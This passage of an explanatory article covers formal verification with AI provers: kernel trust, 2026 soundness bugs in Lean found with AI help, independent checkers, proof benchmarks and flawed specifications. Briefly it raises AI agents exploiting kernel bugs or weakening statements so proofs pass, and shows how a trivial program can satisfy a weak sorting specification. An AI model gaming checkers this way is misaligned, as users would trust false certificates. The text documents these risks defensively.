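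Their theorem avoids this objection by assuming what Lucas had to establish. It takes A's accuracy as given and lets the people in the group H assume it too. The people in H need only this premise and a half-page proof, and do not have to know that their own reasoning is sound in general. The conclusion therefore covers only accurate systems and the people who trust them. Panigrahy and Sharan also accept that human reasoning is error-prone and limited by time and memory, and they do not claim that it is superior overall.

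The phrase "human-level reasoning" still suggests a bigger difference between people and machines than the theorem proves. The theorem compares people who have a premise about A with an A that cannot make full use of that premise. By the same definition, the accurate reviewer R falls short of human-level reasoning, because a colleague can prove that `Reviewed` finishes but R can never approve it.

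### Which gaps review can close

When an AI verifier abstains on ordinary code, a reviewer may be able to help by supplying a loop invariant, simplifying the code or allowing a longer search. The AI can then approve the program, so the theorem does not describe this kind of gap.

To assess the Gödel program of a known verifier A, the reviewer can run A or rely on the premise that A is accurate. If A is accurate, so are the extended verifiers A′, A″ and so on, so the same premise also covers their Gödel programs. A reviewer who is 99% confident that A is accurate can therefore be at least 99% confident in every Gödel program in that sequence.

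If an organisation instructs its reviewers to approve every Gödel program in the sequence, that policy is another fixed procedure with its own Gödel program. A reviewer who trusts A can prove that program correct too, but has to go beyond the policy to approve it.

The organisation could instead let reviewers depart from the rules whenever they have a convincing proof, which would let them close each gap as someone points it out. But to guarantee that its reviewers never approve a faulty program, the organisation has to specify what counts as a convincing proof. If a computer can apply that specification, the review process is a fixed procedure again.

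Denying programs access to the approval register is a simpler precaution. It stops `Reviewed` but not the trace-reading version, which does not need to look up a decision because it contains a copy of the procedure's rules.

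## What a machine-checked proof rests on

A reviewer who certifies a Gödel program assumes that the verifier is accurate. When the verifier is an AI that submits its proofs to a kernel, only the kernel has to be accurate, because the user relies only on proofs the kernel accepts. If the AI gets 9,999 of 10,000 attempts wrong, an accurate kernel rejects all 9,999. A less skilled AI makes the pair abstain more often, but whether their approvals are true still depends on the kernel's accuracy.

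This works even for proofs that nobody could read. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, posted the results of separate checks the same day. An independent kernel called nanoda took 27 minutes and 42 seconds to accept the complete proof. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof is correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

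### The trusted computing base

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for a checked proof to establish something true about the running program. It excludes the AI and the tactics, because the kernel checks what they produce.

Whether the theorem is true depends on:

- the logic, which must not prove false statements
- the kernel, which must apply the rules of that logic correctly
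- the compiler that produced the kernel, and the runtime, the supporting code that manages memory and does arithmetic while the kernel runs
- the operating system and hardware that carry out the check

Whether the running program behaves as the theorem describes also depends on:

- the model of the programming language, which is the formal account of what each instruction does
- the compiler and runtime for the program itself
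- any unverified code that the program calls
- the operating system and hardware on which the program runs

The specification must also be the right one, which no checker can determine.

One easily overlooked part is GMP, an outside library that Lean uses for arithmetic on very large numbers. According to Lean's release notes of 21 August 2026, older versions of GMP contain bugs that can make Lean's results incorrect in rare cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases had included one of those versions.

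A team can choose which parts to trust. One example in Lean's slides from June 2026 is SampCert, a library for publishing statistics without exposing individuals. Amazon runs it in one of its cloud services. A custom tool translates SampCert's verified Lean code for deployment, so the trusted computing base includes that tool instead of Lean's compiler. Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt is written in Rust, and a tool called Aeneas translates it into Lean for verification. If Aeneas misinterpreted a Rust instruction, the proof would be about a slightly different program.

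Dafny has no small kernel that rechecks the work of its solver, Z3. A bug in Z3, or in the translation of programs into formulas, could therefore lead Dafny to approve a faulty program. Lean's developers call Dafny's trusted computing base "vast", though they are comparing it with their own system.

### A verified program that crashed

A machine-checked proof may not cover every input. Claude wrote and verified lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library, in Lean. Its main theorem, that decompression restores the original data, at first covered only data smaller than about a gigabyte. In the slides *Lean*, De Moura (2026) presented the code as proved correct "For every possible input", which omits the size limit. By June, Lean's developers were showing a version without a fixed limit, in which the caller chooses a maximum output size and the theorem covers all data up to that size.

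*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes an attempt to break the library by fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically varied inputs. The blogger had Claude run the tests, but first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing 105,823,818 runs. It also wrote 48 test files by hand, based on known types of zlib vulnerability.

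The tests found no memory faults in the verified code, but they did find two problems elsewhere:

- **An overflow in Lean's runtime.** For an extremely large request, the runtime miscalculated how much memory an array needed and reserved too little, so a program could write past the end. The fault was in every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026, so it could affect unverified programs too.
- **A crash in the archive parser.** This part of lean-zip reads the headers of ZIP files. It accepted the size stated in a header without comparing it with the actual file, so a tiny file that claimed to be enormous made the program run out of memory. Lean-zip has no theorems about this parser.

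The main theorem was true despite both problems. It is about mathematical functions, which never run out of memory or write to the wrong address. It also covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, whereas an attacker can supply any file.

The absence of memory faults is good evidence that the library is memory-safe, but much of that safety may come from Lean as a programming language. Even the parser, which has no theorems, did not corrupt memory when it failed; it tried to allocate too much. The guarantee that decompression always returns the right data comes from the proof. The runs add little independent evidence for it, because the tools that Claude used check for crashes and memory errors, not wrong output.

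The blogger compares the outcome with a 2011 study of the CompCert compiler, in which testers found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation stages.

### When a proof relies on compiled code

A compiler bug usually affects the running program but not the theorem. However, Lean's native evaluation feature lets compiled code do a long calculation, and the kernel accepts the answer without checking it. The theorem then also depends on the compiler being correct.

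While using GPT-5.6 to review code, staff at the security firm Trail of Bits found a text-handling function whose compiled version gave a different answer from its logical definition on an extreme input (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). Using both answers in one proof produced a contradiction, from which any statement follows. The firm used it to “prove” Fermat’s Last Theorem in a few lines.

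The kernel was not at fault. Users could detect the trick because Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and the list for this one included an extra axiom for native evaluation. According to Lean's manual, external checkers cannot check such proofs because they lack access to Lean's compiler, so anyone who needs external checking has to avoid native evaluation. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

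### Faults in the checkers

In 2026, AI models also found many faults in proof checkers. The most serious kind lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement, such as 0 = 1, and therefore a proof of any statement.

In March, Tristan Stérin reported that Claude Opus 4.6, with expert help, had found seven proofs of falsehood in Rocq. The search also found some in independent checkers for Lean, but none in Lean's official kernel. Failing to find any does not show that a kernel is correct, and faults in Lean's official kernel became known in July.

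Patrick Hulin found one of them with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes of 22 July, a malicious program could use it to get any theorem accepted. The program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it would already have had simpler ways to cheat.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean's kernel accepted it. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1.

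De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the error to how the kernel handled certain data types. Lean users can define a type that appears inside another type in its own definition, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. The kernel generates an auxiliary definition for such a type. In some cases, the auxiliary definition omitted part of the original, and the kernel never checked that part. A malformed expression there could lead to a contradiction. Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of falsehood and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later. De Moura stresses that the mistake was in the kernel's code, not in Lean's logic.

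Lean's 10 August release fixed three more soundness faults and a possible fourth, according to its release notes. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported another three, which OpenAI's internal models had found. Lean patched these on 21 August, in its fourth release with soundness fixes in 30 days. According to Lean's release notes of 14 September, these three faults required a deliberately constructed input, so ordinary source code would not have triggered them.

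The number of reported bugs depended on how hard people looked as well as on how many bugs there were. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that Lean's developers had found very few such bugs over many years, until AI models became very good at finding them.

### What the faults mean for the theorem

In July 2026, people trusted Lean's kernel, but it was not accurate in Panigrahy and Sharan's sense. A kernel is not accurate in this sense if it would accept even one false proof, even if every proof people have submitted is valid.

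The Collatz fault would have mattered to anyone who certified the version of the kernel's Gödel program, G, that takes a program and a proof. The fault allowed someone to construct an acceptable "proof" that G always finishes. But G would call itself forever if given its own text and that proof, so the certificate would have been false.

Ordinary proofs are much less exposed to a kernel fault. The certificate for `Max` depends on the kernel checking only one proof correctly, and anyone can recheck that proof with the repaired kernel. If it passes, its acceptance did not depend on the old fault. The certificate for G, however, depends on the kernel correctly checking every proof that a program has the property, so a single false acceptance can invalidate it.

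For ordinary proofs, the main danger is a prover that looks for a fault to exploit. The Lean manual's guidance on validation treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. Breitner notes that some people have wondered whether an AI agent might find it easier to exploit a kernel bug than to write the required proof. As of December 2026, he had not seen an agent try this unless explicitly asked to.

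### Checking the statement

A malicious submission can also change what a theorem means without tampering with the kernel. For example, it could redefine the symbol ≥ so that a specification for `Max` looks right but means something else. Lean's developers built a tool called Comparator to prevent this.

Lean's *Comparator* checks a submitted proof against a theorem statement that the user has written, without a proof, in a trusted file. It builds the submission in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the submission's code can do, and exports the proof as plain data. It then checks that the statement and every definition used in it match the trusted file, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts the proof. Comparator's documentation lists the assumptions behind these checks, including a secure sandbox and a correct kernel. If the user adds nanoda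 as a second kernel, only one of the two has to be correct.

The fault that Hulin found did not affect Comparator, because that fault required the malicious code to run alongside the kernel. The Collatz fault did affect Comparator, because the official kernel still accepted the false proof after export.

People do not always run these checks. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October. About 45% came with Lean code, but as of 12 November nobody had systematically run the tests the post recommends for AI-generated proofs. By contrast, the Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent comparison tools to confirm the statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

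### Using several kernels

A second kernel helps because a user can require both to accept a proof. A false theorem is then approved only if both kernels wrongly accept the same proof. If each accepted one invalid proof in 1,000 and their mistakes were independent, both would accept about one invalid proof in a million.

That calculation applies to accidental errors, but someone who wants to get an invalid proof past both kernels can exploit a different fault in each. The Collatz proof worked this way. Nanoda did not have the official kernel's fault, but a week-old version of it had an unrelated one. The unchecked part of the proof was an expression that this version accepted. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's fault.

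Lean's release notes and de Moura's postmortem show how nanoda would have fared against four of the faults:

| Fault in the official kernel or its runtime | Would nanoda have rejected the false proof? |
|---|---|
| Collatz: part of a data type's definition went unchecked | The current version would, but a week-old version accepted it |
| August: the result of a comparison could depend on earlier comparisons | Yes |
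| August: a check failed to reject a malformed expression | No, nanoda accepted it too |
| August: a counter in the runtime overflowed | Yes, because nanoda does not use Lean's runtime |

Lawrence Paulson, who created the theorem prover Isabelle, doubts that independent checkers are worthwhile. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which one had detected a soundness error that a prover's own kernel had missed. He wrote this in July, before the August faults, two of which the independent checker nanoda would have stopped. Even then, people learned of those faults from Selsam's reports, not from a disagreement between kernels.

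Paulson also argues that systems like Lean put too much into the kernel. In the design he prefers, the programming language ensures that only a small set of basic rules can create theorems, and more complicated constructions are derived from those rules. The Collatz fault supports his argument because it was in the kernel's handling of complicated data types.

Lean's developers have responded by encouraging people to write more checkers. Their public test site, the Lean Kernel Arena, had 36 in late November 2026, in languages from Rust to COBOL. Each is tested on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The official kernel gave the right answer on all of them, but nine checkers accepted at least one invalid proof. Many of the tests come from known faults, so a perfect score does not rule out unknown ones. The checkers are also not all independent. Mario Carneiro's checker, lean4lean, had the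 Collatz fault too because its handling of data types was ported from the official kernel.

### Checkers with proofs of their own

A stronger defence is to prove that the checker is correct, as Harrison did for HOL Light. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a LessWrong post, mentions Candle, a verified version of HOL Light that Kumar helped to write. Candle's correctness proof extends down to the machine code that runs, so it leaves much less to trust than Harrison's proof did. It still depends on the logic, the hardware and the prover that checked Candle's correctness proof. Candle also checks proofs in HOL, not Lean.

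For Lean, the longest-running effort is lean4lean. *Lean4Lean* (2026) reports that it can check all of Mathlib and is 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. Carneiro is still proving that it follows Lean's logic. As of August 2026, the proof of consistency did not cover inductive types, the family of data types involved in the Collatz fault. De Moura thinks completing that part would have exposed the fault.

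Another checker, con-leche, now has a complete proof of consistency. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that every collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot contain a proof of falsehood. The consistency proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's checking algorithm, but not bugs in Lean's compiler or runtime. To guard against those, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler or runtime bug would have to affect both Lean and Rust in the same way to get a false proof past both checkers.

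Since October 2026, Lean has included the checkers con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean, and a single command runs all four alongside the official kernel. The verified checkers handle a narrower range of proofs. In the arena, con-leche made no errors but declined 9 of the 247 tests, including six valid proofs. Lean4lean also accepted no invalid proofs, but it rejected seven valid ones.

The official Lean kernel checked Con-leche's proof, so a fault in that kernel could have let a mistake through, although other kernels can recheck the proof. The proof also assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent, much as Harrison's proof for full HOL needed an extra axiom.

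People who accept that set theory as true have a proof that con-leche's algorithm is accurate, so they can certify its Gödel program. Users of the official kernel have to rely on its track record instead.

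## What AI provers leave unproved in practice

An accurate kernel makes approvals reliable, but an AI prover may never produce a proof for the kernel to check. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, observes that people now ask what remains that nobody can prove. The answer depends on whether a proof is missing because the program is wrong, the prover stopped too early, or the system contains no proof at all. The user often sees the same timeout or error message in all three cases.

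### A loop invariant, and what can go wrong

The following Dafny program squares a number without multiplying. It relies on the fact that the first n odd numbers add up to n², as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9.

```
method Square(n: int) returns (s: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures s == n * n
{
  var i := 0;
  var odd := 1;
  s := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant 0 <= i <= n
    invariant s == i * i
    invariant odd == 2 * i + 1
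  {
    s := s + odd;
    odd := odd + 2;
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The proof has three parts:

1. **The invariants are true before the first pass.** At that point i = 0, s = 0 and odd = 1.
2. **Each pass preserves them.** The new s is i² + 2i + 1, which equals (i + 1)². The new value of `odd` is 2i + 3, which equals 2(i + 1) + 1.
3. **They imply the result when the loop ends.** By then i is at most n but no longer less than n, so i = n and s = n².

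If the programmer leaves out the invariant about `odd`, the other two are still true on every pass, but Dafny can no longer prove that both are. They allow a state in which i = 3, s = 9 and odd = 100, from which the next pass would make s equal to 109 instead of 16. The program never reaches that state, but the proof has to rule it out. An invariant is inductive if its truth before a pass guarantees its truth afterwards. The statement s = i² is true, but it is inductive only together with the fact about `odd`, so the proof requires a stronger claim than the one the programmer cares about.

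The same program can illustrate the other reasons for a missing proof:

| Why there is no proof | Example with `Square` | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The program is wrong | `odd` starts at 2, so `Square(1)` returns 2 | Correct the program |
| The specification is wrong | Without the precondition, `Square(-3)` should return 9 but returns 0 | Correct the specification |
| A specification is too weak to support the proof | A separate function updates `odd`, but its postcondition omits the new value | Strengthen the postcondition |
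| The search ran out of time | The solver uses up its limit on the step with multiplication | Allow more time or add a hint |
| Nobody found a needed invariant | The line about `odd` is missing | Find the invariant |
| The tool cannot express the property | The tool's formulas allow addition but not multiplication | Use a more expressive tool |
| The claim is true but unprovable in the system | Impossible here, because the proof above exists | Add a premise or use a stronger theory |

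An accurate verifier should withhold approval if the program or the specification is wrong. Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem concerns only the last row, where a verifier must abstain on a correct program, such as its own Gödel program.

An AI prover can appear to fail a benchmark problem because the specification is wrong. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used three AI agent systems to audit CLEVER, a Lean benchmark, and found arguable errors in 80 of its 161 reference specifications. When an error makes a specification impossible to meet, the prover is right to give up. Other errors make a specification easier to meet, so the audit does not show how many apparent failures were due to errors in the benchmark.

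### Proofs about 123 existing libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software, so they already had fuzz tests.

The team turned these tests into specifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each theorem covers every input under 64 MB and guarantees that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Claude proved this for 239 test entry points, and Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. The work took a few weeks.

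The theorems are about machine code for RISC-V, an open processor design. Nobody had to rewrite the libraries in a language designed for verification, and a compiler bug cannot undermine the result, because the proof is about the compiler's output. But most computers use other processors and run differently compiled versions of these libraries, which the proofs do not cover.

Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, and OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) both put the amount of proof text at about 180 million lines, while Keles puts it at a billion. OpenNET also reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. The lower total averages about 750,000 lines per entry point, which fits the 600,000-line example much better than the four million implied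 by a billion lines.

Some programs had no proof because they contained bugs. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. When a program needed such a fix, the theorem that it never crashes could be true only of the corrected version.

According to EconoTimes, other targets remained unproved, and Anthropic is publishing their specifications. Those programs may contain bugs that Claude did not find, or they may be correct and have proofs that it missed. The limits of logic do not plausibly explain the missing proofs. Inputs are under 64 MB and memory is fixed, so if the rest of the model is also finite, each program has finitely many possible states. A computer could in principle run the program on every input and stop any run that returned to an earlier state, since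 that run would repeat forever. Every true theorem of this kind therefore has a proof, although the number of inputs to check separately would have more than 150 million digits.

Panigrahy and Sharan's time-limited theorem shows that a verifier may have no shortcut even for a decidable question. But their construction needs a program that calls its own verifier, and there would be no reason to write an XML parsing library that way.

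The model of the computer covers a single thread and Linux's behaviour. It leaves out hardware faults and dynamic linking, in which a program loads libraries as it starts. The theorems also guarantee little about output. An XML reader that returned an empty document for every file would satisfy its theorem, unless the fuzz test contained an assertion that caught the mistake.

Claude proved stronger properties of two other programs. One theorem states that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for the format. The other, proved in Verus, states that an interpreter written in Rust for a subset of Python follows a formal description of CPython, the standard Python implementation. Because the proof cannot show that this description is accurate, the team also compared the interpreter with CPython on more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. The results matched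 in 99.95% of cases, and OpenNET reports that the roughly 850 mismatches were known edge cases.

### Tasks that people had already proved

When an AI fails to prove a new theorem, it may be unclear whether a proof exists. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using 849 functions from eight Rust projects that people had already verified with Verus. The projects include an operating system, a memory allocator and a controller for Kubernetes, which manages groups of servers. For each function, the researchers removed the human proof and asked AI models to write a new one. Verus had accepted the original proofs, so every task was provable with the given specification and tool, and a failure means that the model did not find a proof even though one exists.

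The tasks average 498 lines of specification, compared with 8 to 25 in earlier Verus benchmarks, and the human-written proofs average 54 lines. Yang and colleagues tried two kinds of agent. The first was a general coding agent that could run Verus repeatedly and decide when to stop. The second, built for Verus, chose among more than 16 specialised routines and stopped after 20 steps or 20 minutes.

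| Model | Tasks proved with the general agent | Tasks proved with the Verus agent |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 17% | 41% |
| Qwen3.5 | 25% | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | Not run |

The specialised agent helped the weaker models but hindered the stronger ones, which did better when they could freely explore the code and rerun Verus. Even Sonnet 4.5 got only 3% of its proofs right on the first attempt.

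Memorised proofs do not explain the results. The operating system's code was not public when the two strongest models were trained, yet they did about as well on it as on the rest. Models also completed 33 proofs that the human experts on an operating system project had not yet finished.

Opus 4.5 failed on 52 tasks. Other combinations of model and agent, all weaker overall, proved 15 of them. Luck may explain some of these differences, because each combination had only one attempt per task. No combination proved the other 37, all of which people had proved.

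Opus 4.5 failed 17% of the tasks from the Kubernetes controller. Human experts often proved a property there by strengthening it until it became inductive, as with the line about `odd` in `Square`. But the controller's specifications average 2,037 lines, and the invariant has to hold across every step of a whole system. Yang and colleagues attribute Opus 4.5's failures on the controller to this.

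Sonnet 4.5 also did not work out what code a macro would generate in a storage system. In two operating system projects, some definitions were deliberately hidden, and the proof had to use lemmas about them. Sonnet 4.5 kept trying to see the definitions even though the lemmas were enough.

The human experts had also divided many proofs into lemmas, and the normal tasks include the statements of those lemmas without their proofs. Without these statements, Opus 4.5's success rate on the 460 affected tasks fell from 92% to 87%, and Sonnet 4.5's fell from 71% to 57%. On the Kubernetes controller, Opus 4.5 proved only 41% of the tasks without the statements, at an average cost of $96 per task. Much of the human contribution was therefore choosing the intermediate steps.

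Cost determines when a search stops. Opus 4.5 averaged $13.65 per normal task and $52 without the lemmas. On one controller task, it gave up after spending more than $500, reporting that the "SMT solver is not able to connect the facts" (an SMT solver is an automatic tool like Z3). On the controller tasks, o4-mini ran Verus only 2.6 times on average and stopped in under three minutes, while Sonnet 4.5 ran it 13.6 times.

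Opus 4.5 dates from November 2025, and newer models may prove more than it did. Later benchmarks also test other skills. In Vero, agents write the code as well as the proofs, and *VerusWeave* (2026) covers repairing proofs about concurrent programs, in which several tasks run at once.

A proof search can also fail because it is badly organised. Anthropic reports that Claude's early attempts to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem broke down when the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after the team moved the work to a platform that recorded every theorem statement and how the statements depended on one another. Mathematicians had known since 1995 that the theorem was true, so the early failures were not due to the lack of a proof.

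### Unproved steps inside a verified program

A program can pass a verifier even though part of its proof is missing. In Verus, an `assume` statement makes the tool accept a fact without proof. Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026), in *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, had Claude verify a doubly linked list, in which each item records both the item before it and the item after it. The first version had 75 `assume` statements. Claude removed 64 of them in three rounds:

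- **17** by stating explicitly that the list contains no cycles and proving five new lemmas
- **44** mainly by saving facts before the solver discarded them and by strengthening the specification of a helper function
- **3** by supplying specific values that showed something existed

Most of the missing steps therefore came from incomplete invariants, weak specifications or the way the solver handles facts. The remaining 11 assumptions all concerned one gap. The proof described the list both as a chain of links and as a mathematical sequence, and it had to show that following n links leads to the nth item. Claude did not close this gap during the experiment. People normally prove such statements by induction on n, so there is little reason to suspect that a limit of logic prevented the proof. Verus reported 45 successful verifications and no errors, despite the 11 assumptions.

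The tools caused some of the difficulties. To use a statement about every i, Z3 needs a trigger, a pattern that determines which values of i it tries. With the wrong trigger, Z3 may never try the value that matters, leaving a true invariant unproved with no indication of the cause. Antoneac and colleagues also found that Verus does not fully support versions of the list that use raw pointers, memory addresses that Rust's usual safety checks do not cover.

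*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes rules for keeping gaps in AI-written proofs visible. Hickey directed a group of AI agents that built a compiler, the software to run on it and a processor design, with Lean checking the mathematical claims. Each attempt had a fixed budget, and an agent that used it up had to stop and report the failure. Agents were not allowed to weaken a statement to make it provable. A theorem could rest on an unproved hypothesis only if the theorem's statement named it, where a reader is less likely to miss it than in an `assume` statement inside a long proof.

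### Relative completeness

Stephen Cook's 1978 theorem on relative completeness identifies when a proof about a program exists, whether or not anyone can find it. Cook studied a system of rules that grew out of Tony Hoare's work. Claims in this system have the form "if P is true before the program runs and the program finishes, Q is true afterwards". They do not guarantee that the program finishes. The system handles loops with invariants, as shown for `Square`.

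The theorem covers programs built from assignments, branches and loops, and Cook extended it to some procedures. It states that the system can prove every true claim of this form under two conditions:

- The language of the assertions, such as P, Q and the invariants, can describe every set of program states that a proof may need.
- The proof may use any true statement in that language without proving it, as if an infallible oracle had supplied it.

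The first condition guarantees that every correct loop has a suitable invariant, because "the program can reach this state at the start of a pass" always works. Arithmetic with addition and multiplication of whole numbers can express this invariant for any such loop by encoding the steps of a run as numbers. But the invariant is seldom useful, because proving that it implies the result can be as hard as the original problem. A good invariant, like the one for `Square`, makes the remaining steps easy.

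A tool whose formulas are limited to addition can state some specifications that it cannot prove by Hoare's method. Suppose that a second loop in `Square` subtracts the same odd numbers again, so that the program returns 0. The new specification, s = 0, does not involve multiplication. But the proof needs the fact that s = n² between the two loops, which the tool's formulas cannot express.

The oracle supplies the facts about numbers. `Square`, for example, needs i² + 2i + 1 = (i + 1)², which any prover can handle. But by Gödel's first theorem, no real proof system can prove every truth of arithmetic. By Cook's theorem, all the incompleteness for simple loops therefore comes from the arithmetic rather than the rules about programs.

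### Languages with no complete rules

Edmund Clarke showed in 1979 that some programming languages have no relatively complete Hoare-style proof system, even with the oracle. His main example is a language with five features, all of which Python has: recursion, procedures passed as arguments, procedures defined inside other procedures, global variables, and static scope (the program's text determines what each name refers to).

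The proof considers programs whose variables hold only a few possible values, such as true and false. An oracle for statements about these values is then just a program that tries every combination. The argument continues as follows:

1. Suppose the language had a sound and relatively complete system of rules.
2. A computer could list every proof in the system. For each program that never finishes, the list would contain a proof of "if this program finishes, then false".
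3. The computer could also run the program. It would eventually find either that proof or the end of the run, and so would solve the halting problem for these programs.
4. With all five features, a chain of unfinished procedure calls can store unlimited information, even if each variable is only true or false. Such programs can carry out any computation, so no algorithm solves their halting problem. The supposed system therefore cannot exist.

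This argument does not apply to simple loops. A program with finitely many variables, each with finitely many possible values, can reach only finitely many states, so whether it halts is decidable.

Clarke's theorem rules out a complete set of rules whose assertions describe only a program's ordinary values. It does not make any particular Python program unverifiable. Lean and Rocq can also represent the chain of unfinished calls as a mathematical object and prove theorems about it, so this obstacle does not apply to them, although Gödel's theorem still does.

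### Whether undecidability causes the failures

None of the failures described above was caused by undecidability. The closest thing to an unprovable claim could occur in VeruSAGE-Bench when the lemma statements are missing. A few of the original lemmas were axioms, which Verus accepted without proof and which may not follow from anything else. Yang and colleagues tried to keep these axioms but acknowledge that they may have removed some by mistake. A task that lost an axiom could be impossible to prove, though the cause would be an error in preparing the benchmark.

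Showing that a prover failed because a claim was unprovable requires a proof that the system contains no proof of the claim. Logicians have done this for some programs that do not refer to any verifier. One example is a process that Reuben Goodstein studied in 1944. It starts with a whole number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way. Each step replaces the base with the next whole number and then subtracts 1. Starting from 3, the values are 3, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Starting from 4, the process takes more than 10<sup>121,000,000</sup> steps, but Goodstein proved that it reaches 0 from every starting number.

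A short program that carries out this process and stops at 0 will finish on every input. In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that this cannot be proved in Peano arithmetic. An accurate verifier limited to Peano arithmetic would therefore have to abstain on the program, however long it searched. The logics of Lean and Rocq are strong enough to prove that the program finishes.

Undecidability affects everyday verification less directly. No algorithm can settle every statement about the addition and multiplication of whole numbers, so solvers such as Z3 use methods that sometimes fail to prove provable statements. In the memory allocator from VeruSAGE-Bench, people's proofs for 11 tasks used a special solver for multiplication, while Sonnet 4.5's attempts at those tasks did not. Sonnet 4.5 proved seven of them with lemmas from the standard library and failed on the other four.

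## What people must still check, and how well they do it

After a kernel accepts a proof, people must still decide whether the specification describes what they need and whether the formal model matches the software that will run. In an experiment with 62 people, participants correctly judged fewer than half of the specifications.

### A sorting specification with a missing line

Suppose a team asks an AI for a program that sorts whole numbers, and the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. This Dafny program meets it:

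```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  return [];
}
```

The `ensures` line requires each number in the output to be no larger than any number after it. An empty list has no numbers, so it cannot break this rule. The verifier correctly approves the program, because the program meets the specification.

The specification omits the requirement that the output contain the same numbers as the input. Several obvious ways to add it leave other loopholes. For the input [3, 1, 3], a program could return the following:

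| What the specification requires besides ascending order | An output it allows |
|---|---|
| Nothing | [] |
| The output has the same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| Same length, and every number in the output occurs in the input | [3, 3, 3] |
| Same length, and every number in either list occurs in the other | [1, 1, 3] |
| Each number occurs equally often in both lists | [1, 3, 3] only |

In Dafny, the last version needs one more line, `ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)`, which requires every value to occur the same number of times in `b` as in `a`. Together, the two postconditions allow exactly one output for each input.

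A specification may leave out something the team cares about. For example, if it only requires a program to sort customer orders by date, the program may rearrange orders from the same day, even if the team wants them to stay in their original sequence. The specification also allows a program that takes a year to finish.

### Why no checker can find the missing line

A kernel receives only a formal statement and a proof. It has no information about what a team wants from the program, which can differ between teams.

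*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that returns the position of a value in a list. In [3, 2, 1, 3], the value 3 is at positions 0 and 3. A specification that lets the program return either position would be correct for a team that needs any match but wrong for a team that needs the earliest. A checker that receives the same files from both teams has to give them the same answer, so it would be wrong about one of them.

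A person or a language model can compare the specification with a plain-English description of the task. But if the description doesn't mention repeated values, only the people who want the software can decide how it should handle them. A team could also prove that its specification follows from a more abstract one, but someone would then have to judge the abstract one.

Unlike the gap Panigrahy and Sharan describe, this one is unrelated to self-reference, and adding axioms to the verifier does not help.

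### How AI-written specifications go wrong

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a checker cannot verify that the formal model matches the implementation or that the specification expresses what people want. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification, but most of their evidence comes from academic benchmarks.

One benchmark team asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database whose servers use an algorithm called Raft to agree on its contents. Claude returned essentially the model from the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. In a model of ZooKeeper, a system that coordinates groups of servers, an AI kept outdated votes, whereas the real code replaces a server's old vote with its new one. A proof about that model would concern an election in which old votes still count. Formal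 models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% on syntax but about 46% on agreement with the actual code.

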